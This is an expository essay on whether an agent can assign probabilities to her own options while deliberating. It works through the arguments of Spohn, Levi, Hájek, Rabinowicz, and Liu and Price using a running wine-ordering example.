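# Can an agent predict its own choice while it is still deciding?

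## What it means to predict a choice one is making

People deciding what to do often have some idea of what they will choose. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether they can, or should, assign a probability to that choice while they are still deciding. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, uses the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. A friend who has often eaten with her can say that she is 70% likely to choose the red, and nobody finds this strange. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that the diner herself should not assign such a probability while she is making up her mind, and their view is known by Levi's phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction".

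Either answer can seem obvious. The diner is uncertain what she will order, probability is the standard measure of uncertainty, and she knows her own tastes at least as well as her friend does, so it seems she could assign a probability to ordering the red. But whether she orders the red is up to her, and the natural way for her to find out what she will drink is to choose.

### Credences, options and bets

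A credence, or subjective probability, is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An option is an act that an agent is deciding whether to perform and believes is under her control. Hájek calls the disputed attitude an "option-credence", which is an agent's credence, while deliberating, that she will perform a particular one of her current options. The friend's credence of 0.7 about the diner's choice is not an option-credence, because the friend is not the one choosing.

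Decision theorists use an agent's credences to calculate the expected utility of each option. This is the average of how good the option's outcome would be in each possible state of the world, weighted by the agent's credence in that state. Suppose the diner does not know whether the kitchen will serve beef or fish, and has credence 0.8 in beef and 0.2 in fish. On some scale of her preferences, red wine is worth 10 with beef and 2 with fish, while white is worth 4 with beef and 9 with fish. Red then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and white has 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5. The usual principle of rational choice is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which here is the red. She can calculate these values from her preferences and her credences about the kitchen, without any credence about which wine she will order.

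Other calculations call for a conditional credence, which is a credence in one thing on the supposition of another. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) > 0.

If the friend gives 0.7 to the diner's ordering red, and 0.56 to her ordering red and having a headache tomorrow, the friend's credence in a headache given red is 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8. This definition divides by P(A), so a diner who lacks a credence in ordering red also lacks one in a headache given red. Anyone who denies that she has credences about her own options therefore needs a different account of conditional credence. Hájek, who opposes Levi and Spohn, has long argued for one on other grounds. He points out that even if a proposition G has no probability, the probability of G given G should be 1, so conditional probabilities cannot all be ratios of unconditional ones.

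Two theories of rational choice recur in the debate. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), is the view that an act's value lies in the outcomes one should expect given the evidence that one performs it. Causal decision theory, as the philosopher James Joyce states it in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), is the view that agents should choose acts that cause good outcomes, even when those acts are evidence of bad outcomes that the acts do not cause.

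In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's credence by their willingness to bet. He used "betting" broadly, so that someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* gives the example of a bet that costs 90 and pays 200 if a certain event happens. If an agent would as readily buy this bet as sell it, her betting rate for the event is the price divided by the prize, 90 / 200 = 0.45, and this is also her credence if betting rates measure credences. A buyer with that credence expects to break even, since a 0.45 chance of gaining 110 offsets a 0.55 chance of losing 90. A bet on one's own choice can provide a new reason to make that choice, as when a diner stands to win 200 by ordering red wine, and Spohn and Levi both built arguments on this.

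### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims that Levi's slogan might express. On the weak thesis, an agent facing a choice gives none of her options a probability of 1 or 0, so the diner cannot be certain either that she will order the red or that she will not. On the strong thesis, she gives her options no probabilities at all. A diner with credence 0.7 in red and 0.3 in white satisfies the weak thesis but violates the strong one. The weak thesis has had more adherents, including the economist G. L. S. Shackle, the philosopher Alvin Goldman and Jeffrey. Rabinowicz names Spohn and Levi as the foremost defenders of the strong thesis.

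In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) did not accept this wording of the weak thesis, because a deliberator may be certain that she will take some option or other. If red, white and beer are the only drinks on offer and the diner is sure that she will order exactly one, she gives probability 1 to "red, white or beer", and that is a prediction about her own choice. Levi called the point a quibble, but he replaced the wording with a more exact requirement that each single option remain a serious possibility for her, which means that nothing she fully believes rules it out.

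Levi's version also distinguishes having probability 0 from being impossible. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but it could still fail to. Similarly, an option could have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility. The difference matters only when there are infinitely many options, so it doesn't affect a choice from a wine list.

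Levi restated the strong thesis in the same terms. The diner should have no credence in ordering red, in ordering white or in ordering beer, nor in any partial combination such as "red or white". She should be certain only that she will order one of the three.

The strong thesis also has consequences for propositions that are not about her options. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, drew attention to the reason. Suppose the choice is between red and white, and the diner's credence that the waiter will bring a large glass is 0.9 if she orders red and 0.1 if she orders white. Suppose she also has an unconditional credence of 0.66 in a large glass. Then her credence in ordering red follows by arithmetic:

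P(red) = (0.66 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7.

To avoid assigning a credence to ordering red, she must also avoid assigning one to the large glass. The same is true of any event she thinks is more likely on one option than on the other.

A credence gap is a proposition to which an agent has, or should have, no credence. Hájek explains why these gaps are awkward for expected utility theory. An offer of $1,000,000 if G is true and nothing otherwise is plainly better than getting nothing, but for someone with no credence in G it has no expected utility, so the principle of maximizing expected utility gives no reason to accept it. If the strong thesis is correct, every decision involves such gaps.

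Levi used "prediction" both for full belief about the future and for a judgment of probability. Hájek thinks the ordinary word fits only a definite forecast, since he can give each of a million lottery tickets a credence of one in a million without predicting which will win. He therefore renamed the strong thesis "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", or DARC. Katia Vavova's reply to Hájek, *Deliberation and prediction*, starts from a different claim, that it is not rational, while deliberating, to take into account evidence or predictions about what one is likely to do. A diner could satisfy that requirement and still have a credence of 0.7 that she will order red, as long as she gave it no weight in choosing.

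### What the theses apply to

Most defenders restrict the thesis to the choice an agent is making now. In the afternoon the diner may think it 50% likely that she will have red that evening, and once she has ordered she may be nearly certain. The thesis concerns only the time in between. Levi held that people can predict their own choices at other times in the same way they predict other people's.

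In his early work, Spohn considered the remark "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter", which looks like a probability for an act of his own. He took it to be about his circumstances. He was unlikely to face a decision in which shorts were the best choice, because the weather probably wouldn't be warm enough and nobody was likely to offer him 1,000 marks for wearing them. He wrote that the remark would be out of place once he had to make up his mind about the shorts. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn seemed in 1978 to be considering extending the thesis to future acts, but by 1999 he allowed probabilities for future acts and denied them only for present ones. The line between present and future is also open to dispute. The philosopher Frederic Schick, who defends the weak thesis, holds that a person can agonize over a choice well before the time comes, and that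 the choice is already an option for her then.

An act also differs from the decision to perform it. The diner may decide on red and find that the cellar has run out. Her doubts about the cellar do not count against either thesis, because they are about whether her decision will take effect, not what she will decide. For Levi, an act is an option for an agent only if she is certain that she would perform it if she chose it, so ordering red may be an option for the diner when drinking red is not. Spohn held that what an agent controls depends on the model of the decision. A model that leaves out possible obstacles can treat walking across a room as wholly under someone's control, but a model that follows each step cannot treat the whole walk as a single act.

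If the diner is certain that her decision will take effect, a credence about what she will decide gives her a credence about what she will do. Joyce still distinguishes the decision from the act, writing dA for the decision to do A. Liu and Price (2019) warn in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that some parties to the dispute may have meant the act and others the decision.

Levi's considered claim was weaker than the phrase "crowds out" suggests. He granted that an agent could assign probabilities to what she would do while deliberating about it, and that she could do so without being incoherent. But he objected that these probabilities would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation, and held that she should not use them to calculate the expected value of her options. Spohn's principle, which is primarily for theorists, is that an adequate model of a decision should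 contain no probabilities for the acts in it. Hájek takes Spohn to have held the thesis about agents too, and he mostly criticizes the claim that it is irrational for an agent to have credences about which option she will choose.

There is some reason to say that agents should not predict their own choices while deciding, rather than that they cannot. Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher Howard Sobel, who observed that people deciding what to do are not usually wondering what they will do. Sobel thought that, if asked, they could switch to that question and would find they already had an opinion. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they cannot predict their choices at all. It is compatible with a milder view that Rabinowicz also describes, on which a person has such an opinion but cannot use it in making her decision.

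### History and main positions

The idea that action looks different to the agent and to the observer has a Kantian background. Kant held in 1788 that a man's conduct might be as predictable as an eclipse and the man still be free, though he applied the perspectives of nature and freedom to other people's actions as well as to one's own. Ramsey came closer to the modern thesis in *General Propositions and Causality* (1929, published posthumously), where he wrote that a person deliberating about an act is dealing with "something it is within our power to make true or false". Spohn stated the principle for decision models in 1977 and remarked that probably anyone would find it absurd to suppose that people have probabilities for what is under their control. Levi, whom Spohn and Teddy Seidenfeld had urged towards the strong thesis, defended it from the late 1980s, and his slogan appears in *The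 Covenant of Reason* (1997). Rabinowicz and Joyce published separate criticisms in 2002. Levi answered Rabinowicz in 2007, and Hájek attacked the thesis in 2016. Liu and Price (2018) replied to Hájek that the thesis has a sound core and that the dispute is partly about words. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft for the Aristotelian Society, contrasts asking whether you will lose with asking whether to lose. It traces the view of the future that comes from a decision to the agent's reasons for acting.

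Four positions have emerged from this literature.

- Spohn and Levi hold that option-credences do no useful work in deliberation and that a deliberating agent should not have them.
- Hájek and Rabinowicz hold that they are credences like any others, and that a rational agent may have them while she decides.
- Joyce and the philosopher David Velleman hold that forming an intention involves forming a belief about what one will do, and that this belief makes itself true.
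- Ramsey and, in more recent work, Huw Price hold that what to do is not a factual question for the person deciding, so that until she has decided there is nothing for her to have a credence about.

These positions are sometimes closer than they look. Liu and Price argue that Ramsey and Joyce describe nearly the same process and differ mainly over whether an intention should be called a belief.

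## The case against probabilities for one's own options: Spohn and Levi

Spohn and Levi both started from the idea that people's credences show in the bets they would accept. Each argued that a bet on one's own choice differs from other bets, so no ordinary credence could explain a person's readiness to take it. Spohn also argued, more simply, that decision-makers have no use for a credence about their own choice.

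### Spohn's bet

Suppose the diner has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tonight. She would refuse to pay 10 for a bet on rain with a prize of 15, or 4 for one with a prize of 6, because the rate (price divided by prize) is two thirds in both cases, which is higher than her credence.

Spohn observed that a bet on her own order is different, because she can win it by ordering the wine she bet on. Her net gain is then the prize minus the price of the bet. On his account, she accepts the bet if this gain is large enough to make that wine her best option, and otherwise refuses it.

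In Rabinowicz's numerical example, white is better than red by 4 units of utility, so a bet on red changes her choice only if it offers a gain of more than 4. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 offers a gain of 5, so she takes it and orders red. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 offers a gain of only 2, so she refuses it and orders white. Yet the betting rate is two thirds in both cases. By the same reasoning, she would pay 90 for a prize of 100 but refuse to pay 1 for a prize of 4. No single betting rate fits this behaviour, so if credences are betting rates, she has no credence that she will order red.

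This reasoning depends on the diner being certain that she will order red once she has bet on it. Rabinowicz objects that betting on an act is not the same as deciding to perform it. The diner may be sure that a decision to order red would take effect, and still doubt that she would make that decision after betting. If so, the 10 she might lose is a reason to refuse the bet. She would have no such doubt if she were certain that she would act rationally. But if she were certain of that and could work out which option is rational, she would be certain what she will do, which the weak thesis rules out. On this reading, Spohn could establish the strong thesis only by denying the weak one.

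Rabinowicz therefore gives a version of the argument on Spohn's behalf that doesn't require certainty. Before anyone mentions a bet, the diner thinks she will probably order white. When someone offers her the bet with a gain of 5, she thinks she will probably take it and then probably order red. The offer has raised her credence in ordering red. But a betting rate is supposed to be a standing readiness to accept certain bets if they come up, and it can't depend on whether anyone actually offers one. So her betting behaviour can't measure the credence she had before the offer.

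This version is too broad because it also applies to later choices, which most defenders of the strong thesis do not intend the thesis to cover. If the diner is offered a bet today that she will order a particular wine tomorrow, the bet gives her a reason to order it, so the offer changes her credence about tomorrow's choice in the same way. Hájek raises a similar objection to Spohn's original argument, in which deliberation plays no part.

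Rabinowicz considers separating the two cases by supposing that the diner will forget the bet on tomorrow's wine as soon as she has placed it, and will hear of it again only after the meal. The bet then gives her no extra reason to order the red, so the price she would pay for it can show her credence. A defender of the strong thesis can say that this device fails for tonight's choice, because the diner is deciding about the wine and the bet at the same moment and has no time to forget. Forgotten bets are a fiction, but theorists already rely on fictions when they measure credences by bets. For example, they imagine a bookmaker with no hidden motives, because a real offer to bet may make people suspect that the person offering it has private information.

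### Levi's four options

If the diner decides about the wine and the bet at the same moment, it is natural to treat the two as one decision. She then has four options, since she can take or refuse the bet with either wine. Levi's argument is about a choice of this kind.

This time red is the better choice, with the same values as in the earlier example, 8.4 for red and 5 for white. Someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she orders the red. The price and prize are in the same units of utility. The table gives the value of each combination at three prices.

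| Option | Value | Price 9 | Price 10 | Price 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet and order red | 8.4 + 10 − price | 9.4 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Take the bet and order white | 5 − price | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| Refuse the bet and order red | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Refuse the bet and order white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the bet costs less than 10, her best option is to take it and order red. At exactly 10, this is as good as refusing the bet and ordering red, and above 10 it is worse. The most she should pay is therefore the whole prize, so her betting rate for red is 10 / 10 = 1. The rate would still be 1 if red were only slightly better than white. If betting rates are credences, she has credence 1 that she will order red and credence 0 that she will order white. Levi took this to be full belief, because the most she should pay is exactly the prize, not even infinitesimally less.

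Rabinowicz remarked that if red and white were equally good, the same reasoning would seem to give each of them a betting rate of 1, which is incoherent, since she will order only one. Levi replied that no rational person would pay the full prize for both bets. When two options tie, he said, their equal value determines only that the rate for "red or white" is 1, and leaves open how much she should pay for a bet on either one.

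Rabinowicz's main objection is that the table shows which combinations the diner would choose, whereas her betting rate should depend on whether she would take the bet on its own. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but is not willing to accelerate if he has some doubt that he will swerve. Similarly, the diner may be willing to pay 10 for the bet together with ordering red. But if she has any doubt that she will order red, she shouldn't pay 10 for the bet alone, because she could lose 10 and has nothing to gain.

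Levi answered that this doubt does not arise in the example. Taking the bet and ordering red is one of the diner's four options, so on his account of options she is sure that she would do both if she chose to. He thought that a bet "on its own" belongs to a different situation, in which she can accept or refuse the bet but has no control over the wine. She could then have an ordinary credence about which wine it will be, because she would not be deliberating about it. He also did not accept that she has the same betting rate for red in every situation.

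Rabinowicz had anticipated much of this reply and found it convincing "as far as it goes". He agrees that if all credences are betting rates, a person has no credences about the options she is choosing between, but he rejects the assumption that all credences are betting rates.

### Levi's argument from vacuity

The table alone does not show that anything is wrong with the diner's being certain that she will order red, so Levi used the weak thesis to argue that something is. If she is certain, then ordering white is not a serious possibility for her, and by the weak thesis it is not an option for her. Her only remaining option is to order red, which she should choose anyway.

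The same happens with longer menus. Suppose red and beer are equally good and white is worse. A bet on "red or beer" then has a rate of 1, so she is certain that she will not order white, and white is no longer available. Levi called an option admissible if the principles of rational choice do not rule it out. He showed that if the diner's credences about her options set her betting rates, all her available options are admissible, so the principles apply only "vacuously". Levi thought that people use these principles to police their own choices, and that the principles must therefore sometimes rule out an available option. He concluded that a deliberating agent should not have such credences.

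Hájek disputes several of these steps. He doubts that a rational agent must be certain that she will choose rationally. Her rationality is contingent, and her evidence about it is inconclusive and might be misleading. Even if she were certain that she is rational now, she might not be certain that she will still be rational when it is time to choose, or that she will choose at all.

This is plausible as a description of people, but Levi derived their certainty of their own rationality from the four options rather than simply assuming it, and his calculation doesn't use the diner's opinion of her own rationality. To resist the derivation, Hájek also has to deny that her betting rate is her credence, which he does on other grounds.

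Another of Hájek's objections does not depend on that denial. Even a person who is certain that she will choose rationally may need time to work out which option is rational, and until then the inferior options remain serious possibilities for her. The table assumes that the diner already knows what each wine is worth to her, so it does not make her certain that she will order red while she is still comparing them. Hájek considers the answer that an ideally rational agent would see the best option at once. He replies that such an agent would not need to deliberate, so the slogan should then be that rationality crowds out deliberation.

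He also argues that ties are an exception. If red and white are equally good, both are admissible and available, yet the diner still has a real choice to make. If she leaves it to a fair coin, she should have a credence of 0.5 in each wine. Levi could accept that principles of choice exclude neither wine here, since he required only that they sometimes exclude something. But his answer about ties leaves the betting rate for each wine undetermined, so his argument gives no reason against her credence of 0.5.

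Rabinowicz had presented Levi and Spohn as arguing that an agent cannot have betting rates for her options "on pain of contradiction or incoherence". In his 2007 reply, Levi also denied that his argument showed this. He said that a person who thinks only one option is open to her is not inconsistent, but believes, in ordinary language, that she has no choice. His objection was that if agents had such betting rates, principles of choice would do nothing in their deliberation. Someone who did not mind that result could accept it without contradiction.

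He also stated a condition he had left out of his earlier versions, that the argument applies only if the credence is also a betting rate. He said he could not blame Rabinowicz for missing it. His mature position is therefore a dilemma. If credences about one's own options guide bets, principles of choice become vacuous, and if they do not, the credences serve no purpose.

### Ramsey's gambles

Liu and Price reach a similar result from Ramsey's method of measuring belief. Ramsey considered gambles of the form "α if p is true, β if p is false", where α and β are things the agent values. If her preferences among such gambles satisfy certain coherence conditions, they determine both her credences and her utilities. Liu and Price ask what gamble could measure her credence that she will accept another gamble she is considering now.

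Suppose the diner is considering a gamble that pays 10 if the kitchen serves beef and nothing otherwise. With a credence of 0.8 in beef, she values it at 8. To find out her credence that she will accept it, someone offers her a second gamble, which pays 3 if she accepts the first and 1 if she does not. Accepting both is worth 8 + 3 = 11, accepting only the first is worth 8, accepting only the second is worth 1, and declining both is worth 0. She can work out all four values without assigning a credence to her accepting the first gamble. The second gamble adds a fixed reward to each possible decision about the first, and she can be sure of getting whichever reward she prefers.

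The four values are much like those in Levi's table. Levi calculated a betting rate of 1 and argued that it could not be her credence, whereas Liu and Price hold that her response to the second gamble does not measure belief at all. They compare Ramsey's agent to someone setting a bank of switches while an observer infers her credences from the pattern. A bet on the position of one switch gives her another reason to set it that way, so the observer learns nothing from the bet about how likely she thought that position was.

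Liu and Price limit this result to choices the agent is making now and to Ramsey's model. A bet on whether she will accept a gamble on some other occasion raises no difficulty. The model is also easy to extend. They imagine an agent who carries a digital assistant that keeps probabilities for her possible acts, and a theorist who uses the assistant's figures wherever the agent has none of her own. The combined system has probabilities for the agent's present options. They therefore agree with Rabinowicz that other models of credence can include the probabilities Ramsey's leaves out.

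### Credences that bets do not measure

All these arguments about betting depend on how closely credences are connected to bets. Hájek argues that this connection fails in cases that have nothing to do with choosing. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because the prospect of winning might keep him awake. This is a reason not to measure his confidence with such a bet, but it hardly shows that he has no confidence when there is no bet.

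A defender could answer that the bet would work if Hájek placed it and then forgot it. He would sleep as usual, and the price he had been willing to pay would reflect his ordinary confidence. But the diner has no time to forget a bet on the wine she is choosing now. The sleep example shows that a bet can fail to measure a credence that exists, but it does not give a way to measure credences about present choices.

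Rabinowicz tries to provide one using what he calls a betting commitment. The diner agrees to a price C and a prize S for a bet that she will order red, and commits to buy or sell the bet, whichever the other party later demands. She has no idea which it will be. Ordering red would benefit her if she were the buyer and hurt her if she were the seller, so the commitment gives her no new reason to order either wine.

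Suppose she has a credence P(red). Buying the bet then has an expected value of P(red) × S − C, and selling it has the opposite value, C − P(red) × S. If the chance that she will have to buy is p, the commitment is worth

p × (P(red) × S − C) + (1 − p) × (C − P(red) × S).

Rabinowicz supposes that she is so uncertain about the demand that she must consider every value of p from 0 to 1. For choices of this kind he borrows a cautious rule that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Refusing the commitment is worth 0. Accepting it has a lowest value below 0 unless buying and selling are both worth exactly 0, and that happens only when

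P(red) = C / S.

If her credence is 0.7 and the prize is 10, she will accept the commitment only at a price of 7. At a price of 6, buying would be worth 1 but selling would be worth −1, so she would refuse.

Rabinowicz does not offer this as a practical test. People usually have some idea whether they will have to buy or sell, and once the diner thinks buying is more likely, she has a new reason to order red. The result also depends on the rule for choosing under uncertainty. Levi's rule gives weight to the worst possible outcome, and under it she should refuse the commitment even at a price of 7.

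Levi could also combine the commitment with the choice of wine, as he did with the ordinary bet. If she orders red, the commitment brings her either a gain of S − C or a loss of the same size. On the cautious rule, she would agree only if the price equalled the prize, so the betting rate would again be 1. Rabinowicz's derivation works only if she values the commitment using a credence about what she will order, and a defender of the strong thesis says she should not have one. The derivation shows how such a credence could be connected with betting, but gives no independent reason to think she has it.

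### Spohn's argument that such credences have no use

Spohn's simpler argument does not use bets. According to Spohn, what matters to a decision-maker is how much she likes each act, which depends on what she believes would result from it and how much she likes those results. The diner values red at 8.4 and white at 5, so she should order the red whether her credence that she will do so is 0.1 or 0.9.

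Spohn also takes this as a reason to leave such credences out of decision models. Models are meant to describe beliefs and desires that show in a person's choices and preferences, and nobody could tell from the diner's choices or preferences how likely she thought she was to order red. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn told him privately that this argument is what makes the strong thesis intuitively plausible.

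Hájek points out that some theories of rational choice, including Jeffrey's, do use these credences. He also questions whether the thesis would follow if none did, using an example from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In the statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory, a person's preferences about which state of the world is actual play no part in her choice, because she can't affect which state is actual. It would be strange to conclude that she has no such preferences. The diner may hope that the kitchen is serving beef even though this hope makes no difference to what she should order. Hájek thinks the main purpose of credences is to represent uncertainty, and that guiding decisions is only one of their uses.

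Levi rejected this view partly for a reason that Spohn did not share. As a pragmatist, Levi held that even theoretical inquiry has goals, and that people should judge changes of opinion by how well they serve those goals. He thought that probabilities are useful only for calculating expected values, in theoretical inquiry as in practical decisions. He accepted other measures of how strongly someone believes something, and preferred one based on Shackle's work, which he used to decide when a belief is strong enough to adopt fully.

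Rabinowicz replies that having no use for a credence is not a reason to get rid of it. If the diner thought in the afternoon, on good evidence, that she would probably order red, she still has that evidence when the waiter arrives, and beginning to deliberate does not discredit it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that the earlier credence need only be suspended, like the information on an airport arrivals board while the display refreshes.

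Rabinowicz also thinks the credence could be useful. An option that looks unattractive and that the diner is very unlikely to choose deserves less of her time, so a rough idea of what she will do can help her decide what to think about. Her credences may also change as she leans one way or the other, and those changes may affect which option looks best. Rabinowicz prints Spohn's reply that both suggestions treat decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberating. Spohn considers it entirely inadequate for that purpose and thinks no adequate theory of the process exists.

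Spohn later brought the causes of action into decision theory by adding "reflexive" models in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. These models represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her to act, while ordinary decision models represent only those attitudes.

Levi's pragmatism makes Rabinowicz's question harder for him to answer. If people should change their opinions only when doing so serves their goals, the diner needs a reason to give up her afternoon credence, and Hájek doubts that Levi can supply one. Levi argues that the credence would make principles of choice vacuous, but by his own account this happens only if she uses it to set betting rates. If she keeps the credence without using it that way, it does no harm, so his standard gives her no reason to abandon it.

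## The case that such probabilities are ordinary and allowed: Hájek and Rabinowicz

If nothing requires the diner to give up her afternoon credence, she presumably still has it when the waiter arrives. Hájek thinks this should be the default view, since she is uncertain what she will order and credences represent uncertainty. He and Rabinowicz add that denying her this credence creates problems, some of them well beyond her choice of wine.

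### Comparing one's own options

Hájek finds it clear that people can compare how likely they are to choose each option while they deliberate. He imagines a restaurant that offers red wine with dinner, red wine followed by port with dessert, and a shot of petrol. A diner judges that she is more likely to have the red than to have the red and then the port, and that the petrol is least likely. If she can make these comparisons, he sees no special difficulty in her assigning numerical probabilities.

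The comparisons prove less than they seem to. Whenever she has red and then port, she has red, so she can know by logic alone, without a credence in either, that having both is no more likely than having red. She is also surely certain that she won't drink the petrol, so on Levi's weak thesis it isn't one of her options.

His better example is someone choosing between jobs at two universities, a decision that takes weeks. The dean at one of them then adds $10,000 to the salary. She would naturally think she is now more likely to go there, although she hasn't decided. If she reacts by looking up house prices near that university, she seems to have revised both her opinion of the job and her opinion about whether she will take it. A defender of the strong thesis would have to say that only her opinion of the job has changed.

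### What a gap would break

Bayesians hold that people should revise their credences by conditionalization. When someone learns E and nothing else, her new credence in any proposition X should equal her old credence in X given E:

P_new(X) = P(X | E), provided that P(E) > 0.

Suppose that in the afternoon the diner has credence 0.8 in beef and 0.2 in fish, and that her credence in ordering red is 0.8 given beef and 0.3 given fish. Her overall credence in ordering red is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. If she learns that the kitchen is serving beef, this credence rises to 0.8.

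On the strong thesis, this credence disappears when she starts to deliberate, and when she finishes she has a credence of about 1 in ordering whichever wine she picked. Hájek objects that neither change is a case of conditionalization. When she opens the wine list, she has learned nothing that counts against her earlier estimate. When she settles on red, she cannot conditionalize on ordering red, because she would need to have had a positive credence in it beforehand.

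He has a remedy for the second problem, since he thinks conditional credences are basic and need not be ratios. The diner could then have a credence that she will get a headache given that she chooses red, without having any credence that she will choose red. Once she has chosen red, she could adopt that conditional credence as her credence in a headache. This doesn't explain why her earlier credence should disappear.

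The thesis also conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, a person's current credence should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In the afternoon, the diner has a credence of 0.5 that she will order red, and she knows that she will be deliberating at seven o'clock. If she will have no credence then, there is nothing to average, so Reflection implies that she should have no credence in the afternoon either. Yet Levi and other defenders of the strong thesis say that her afternoon credence is acceptable.

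The strong thesis also conflicts with David Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which, roughly, someone who knows the objective chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. Hájek supposes that the diner learns, while still deliberating, that the chance of her choosing red is 0.7. The principle then requires her to have a credence of 0.7, but the strong thesis forbids her to have any. The same conflict arises with any source whose probabilities she thinks she should adopt. Lewis makes an exception for people who have information about the outcome that bypasses the chance, and a defender of the thesis might argue that a deliberating agent has such information about her own choice. But this would show only that her credence need not be 0.7, not that she should have none.

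Credences with gaps can still be coherent. Rabinowicz suggests that they are acceptable as long as they could be extended to a complete set that obeys the laws of probability. Hájek has long argued that some probability gaps exist. His usual examples are esoteric, such as sets too irregular to be assigned a size, whereas the strong thesis implies that gaps occur in every decision.

### Learning that the agent is oneself

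Hájek also describes a person who knows a great deal about an agent facing a decision, including the agent's options, preferences and habits, and who has a credence about what the agent will choose. She then discovers that she is the agent. She has lost no evidence, so it would be odd if the discovery left her without a credence.

In a harder version, the agent knows that she is one of two people but not which. Suppose the diner has forgotten whether she is at table 4 or table 5, and thinks each is equally likely. Her credence that the diner at table 4 will order red is 0.6, her credence that the diner at table 5 will is 0.8, and neither depends on which of them she is. Her credence that she herself will order red is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. To avoid having a credence about her own choice, she must give up at least one of the other two, and since she has no reason to keep one rather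 than the other, she should give up both.

If she is 99.9% sure that she is at table 4, the sum comes to 0.6002, and she would still have to give up a credence about the diner at table 5, who is almost certainly a stranger. If the thesis applied only to the agent she really is, she could violate it without any way of finding out, which Hájek thinks is an odd requirement to place on her.

A defender could say that a person isn't yet deliberating about a decision if she doesn't know it is hers. That may help with the first version until she discovers the decision is hers, but a diner who has forgotten her table number can still deliberate.

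### How gaps spread

The two tables are an instance of a general result, which the earlier example of the large wine glass also relied on. Let A be an option and E any other proposition. By the laws of probability,

P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not-A) × (1 − P(A)).

Collecting the terms that contain P(A) gives

P(E) − P(E | not-A) = P(A) × [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)],

and therefore, as long as E is not equally likely either way,

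P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, which would worry his wife. Suppose his credence that she will worry is 0.9 if he goes to Iraq, 0.1 if he doesn't, and 0.3 overall. His credence that he will go to Iraq must then be (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. If he isn't allowed to have that credence, he isn't allowed to have the overall credence of 0.3 that she will worry either.

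The gaps extend to other people's choices and his own later ones. If he has a twin who tends to choose as he does, he can have no credence about what the twin will choose. If he is deciding between pizza and Chinese food this Tuesday, and thinks he will probably choose the same thing next Tuesday, he can have no credence about next Tuesday's dinner. Levi allowed people to predict their own later choices, but they can't do so when they expect those choices to resemble the present one, as people with steady habits often do.

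Rabinowicz shows that conditional credences can have the same effect without any credence in E, a point he says Levi stressed to him. Suppose the diner's friend wrote down a guess this morning, either "red" or "white". The diner gives 0.8 to the friend's having written "red" if she orders red, and 0.2 if she doesn't. She also gives 0.8 to her ordering red if the friend wrote "red", and 0.2 if not. Writing r for her credence in ordering red and w for her credence that the friend wrote "red",

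r = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) and w = 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r).

The only solution is r = w = 0.5. To keep the gap she must therefore drop some of her conditional credences as well. (A perfect correlation is an exception, because with 1 and 0 in place of 0.8 and 0.2 both equations reduce to r = w.)

Spohn and Levi knew that the gaps spread, and accepted it. This does little harm to the decision itself, because the figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are all the holidaymaker needs to know about his wife's worrying to make his choice. But it leaves him unable to answer other questions while he is deciding. If a relative asks how likely his wife is to be worried next month, he has no answer until he has booked, even if he had a good one last week.

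Accepting option-credences has a drawback too, because it weakens a well-known argument that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. The argument relies on Savage's theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility with probabilistic credences. Elliott (2016), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out that the theorem covers only credences about states of the world, not credences about the agent's acts or about outcomes that depend on them. The argument therefore supports its full conclusion only if people have no credences of those other kinds. Elliott thinks they can have them, and he finds the strong thesis implausible and poorly motivated. Anyone who agrees with him needs another reason to say that option-credences should obey the laws of probability.

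### Deciding what to think about

Rabinowicz suggests that a person's credences about which option she will choose can guide her attention. This extends Levi's weak thesis from options she is certain she won't take to unattractive ones she thinks she is very unlikely to take. For example, a diner with a list of forty wines can reasonably study only the five or six she might order.

It is less clear that she needs the credence while she deliberates. She could use her afternoon opinion to make a shortlist, then set that opinion aside and deliberate about the wines that are left. This works for wine, but in a long decision, such as the one about the two jobs, a person has to keep deciding which considerations are worth another week of thought. Each time, she would need an up-to-date idea of which option she is likely to choose.

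### The detective in the garden

Liu and Price answer the complaint about gaps by comparing deliberation with other kinds of thinking that take time. In their example, the detective Marple is 75% confident until lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. A constable who reported that afternoon that she was 75% confident would mislead his superiors, but he would have no other figure to give them. Liu and Price call this a "Benign Updating Gap".

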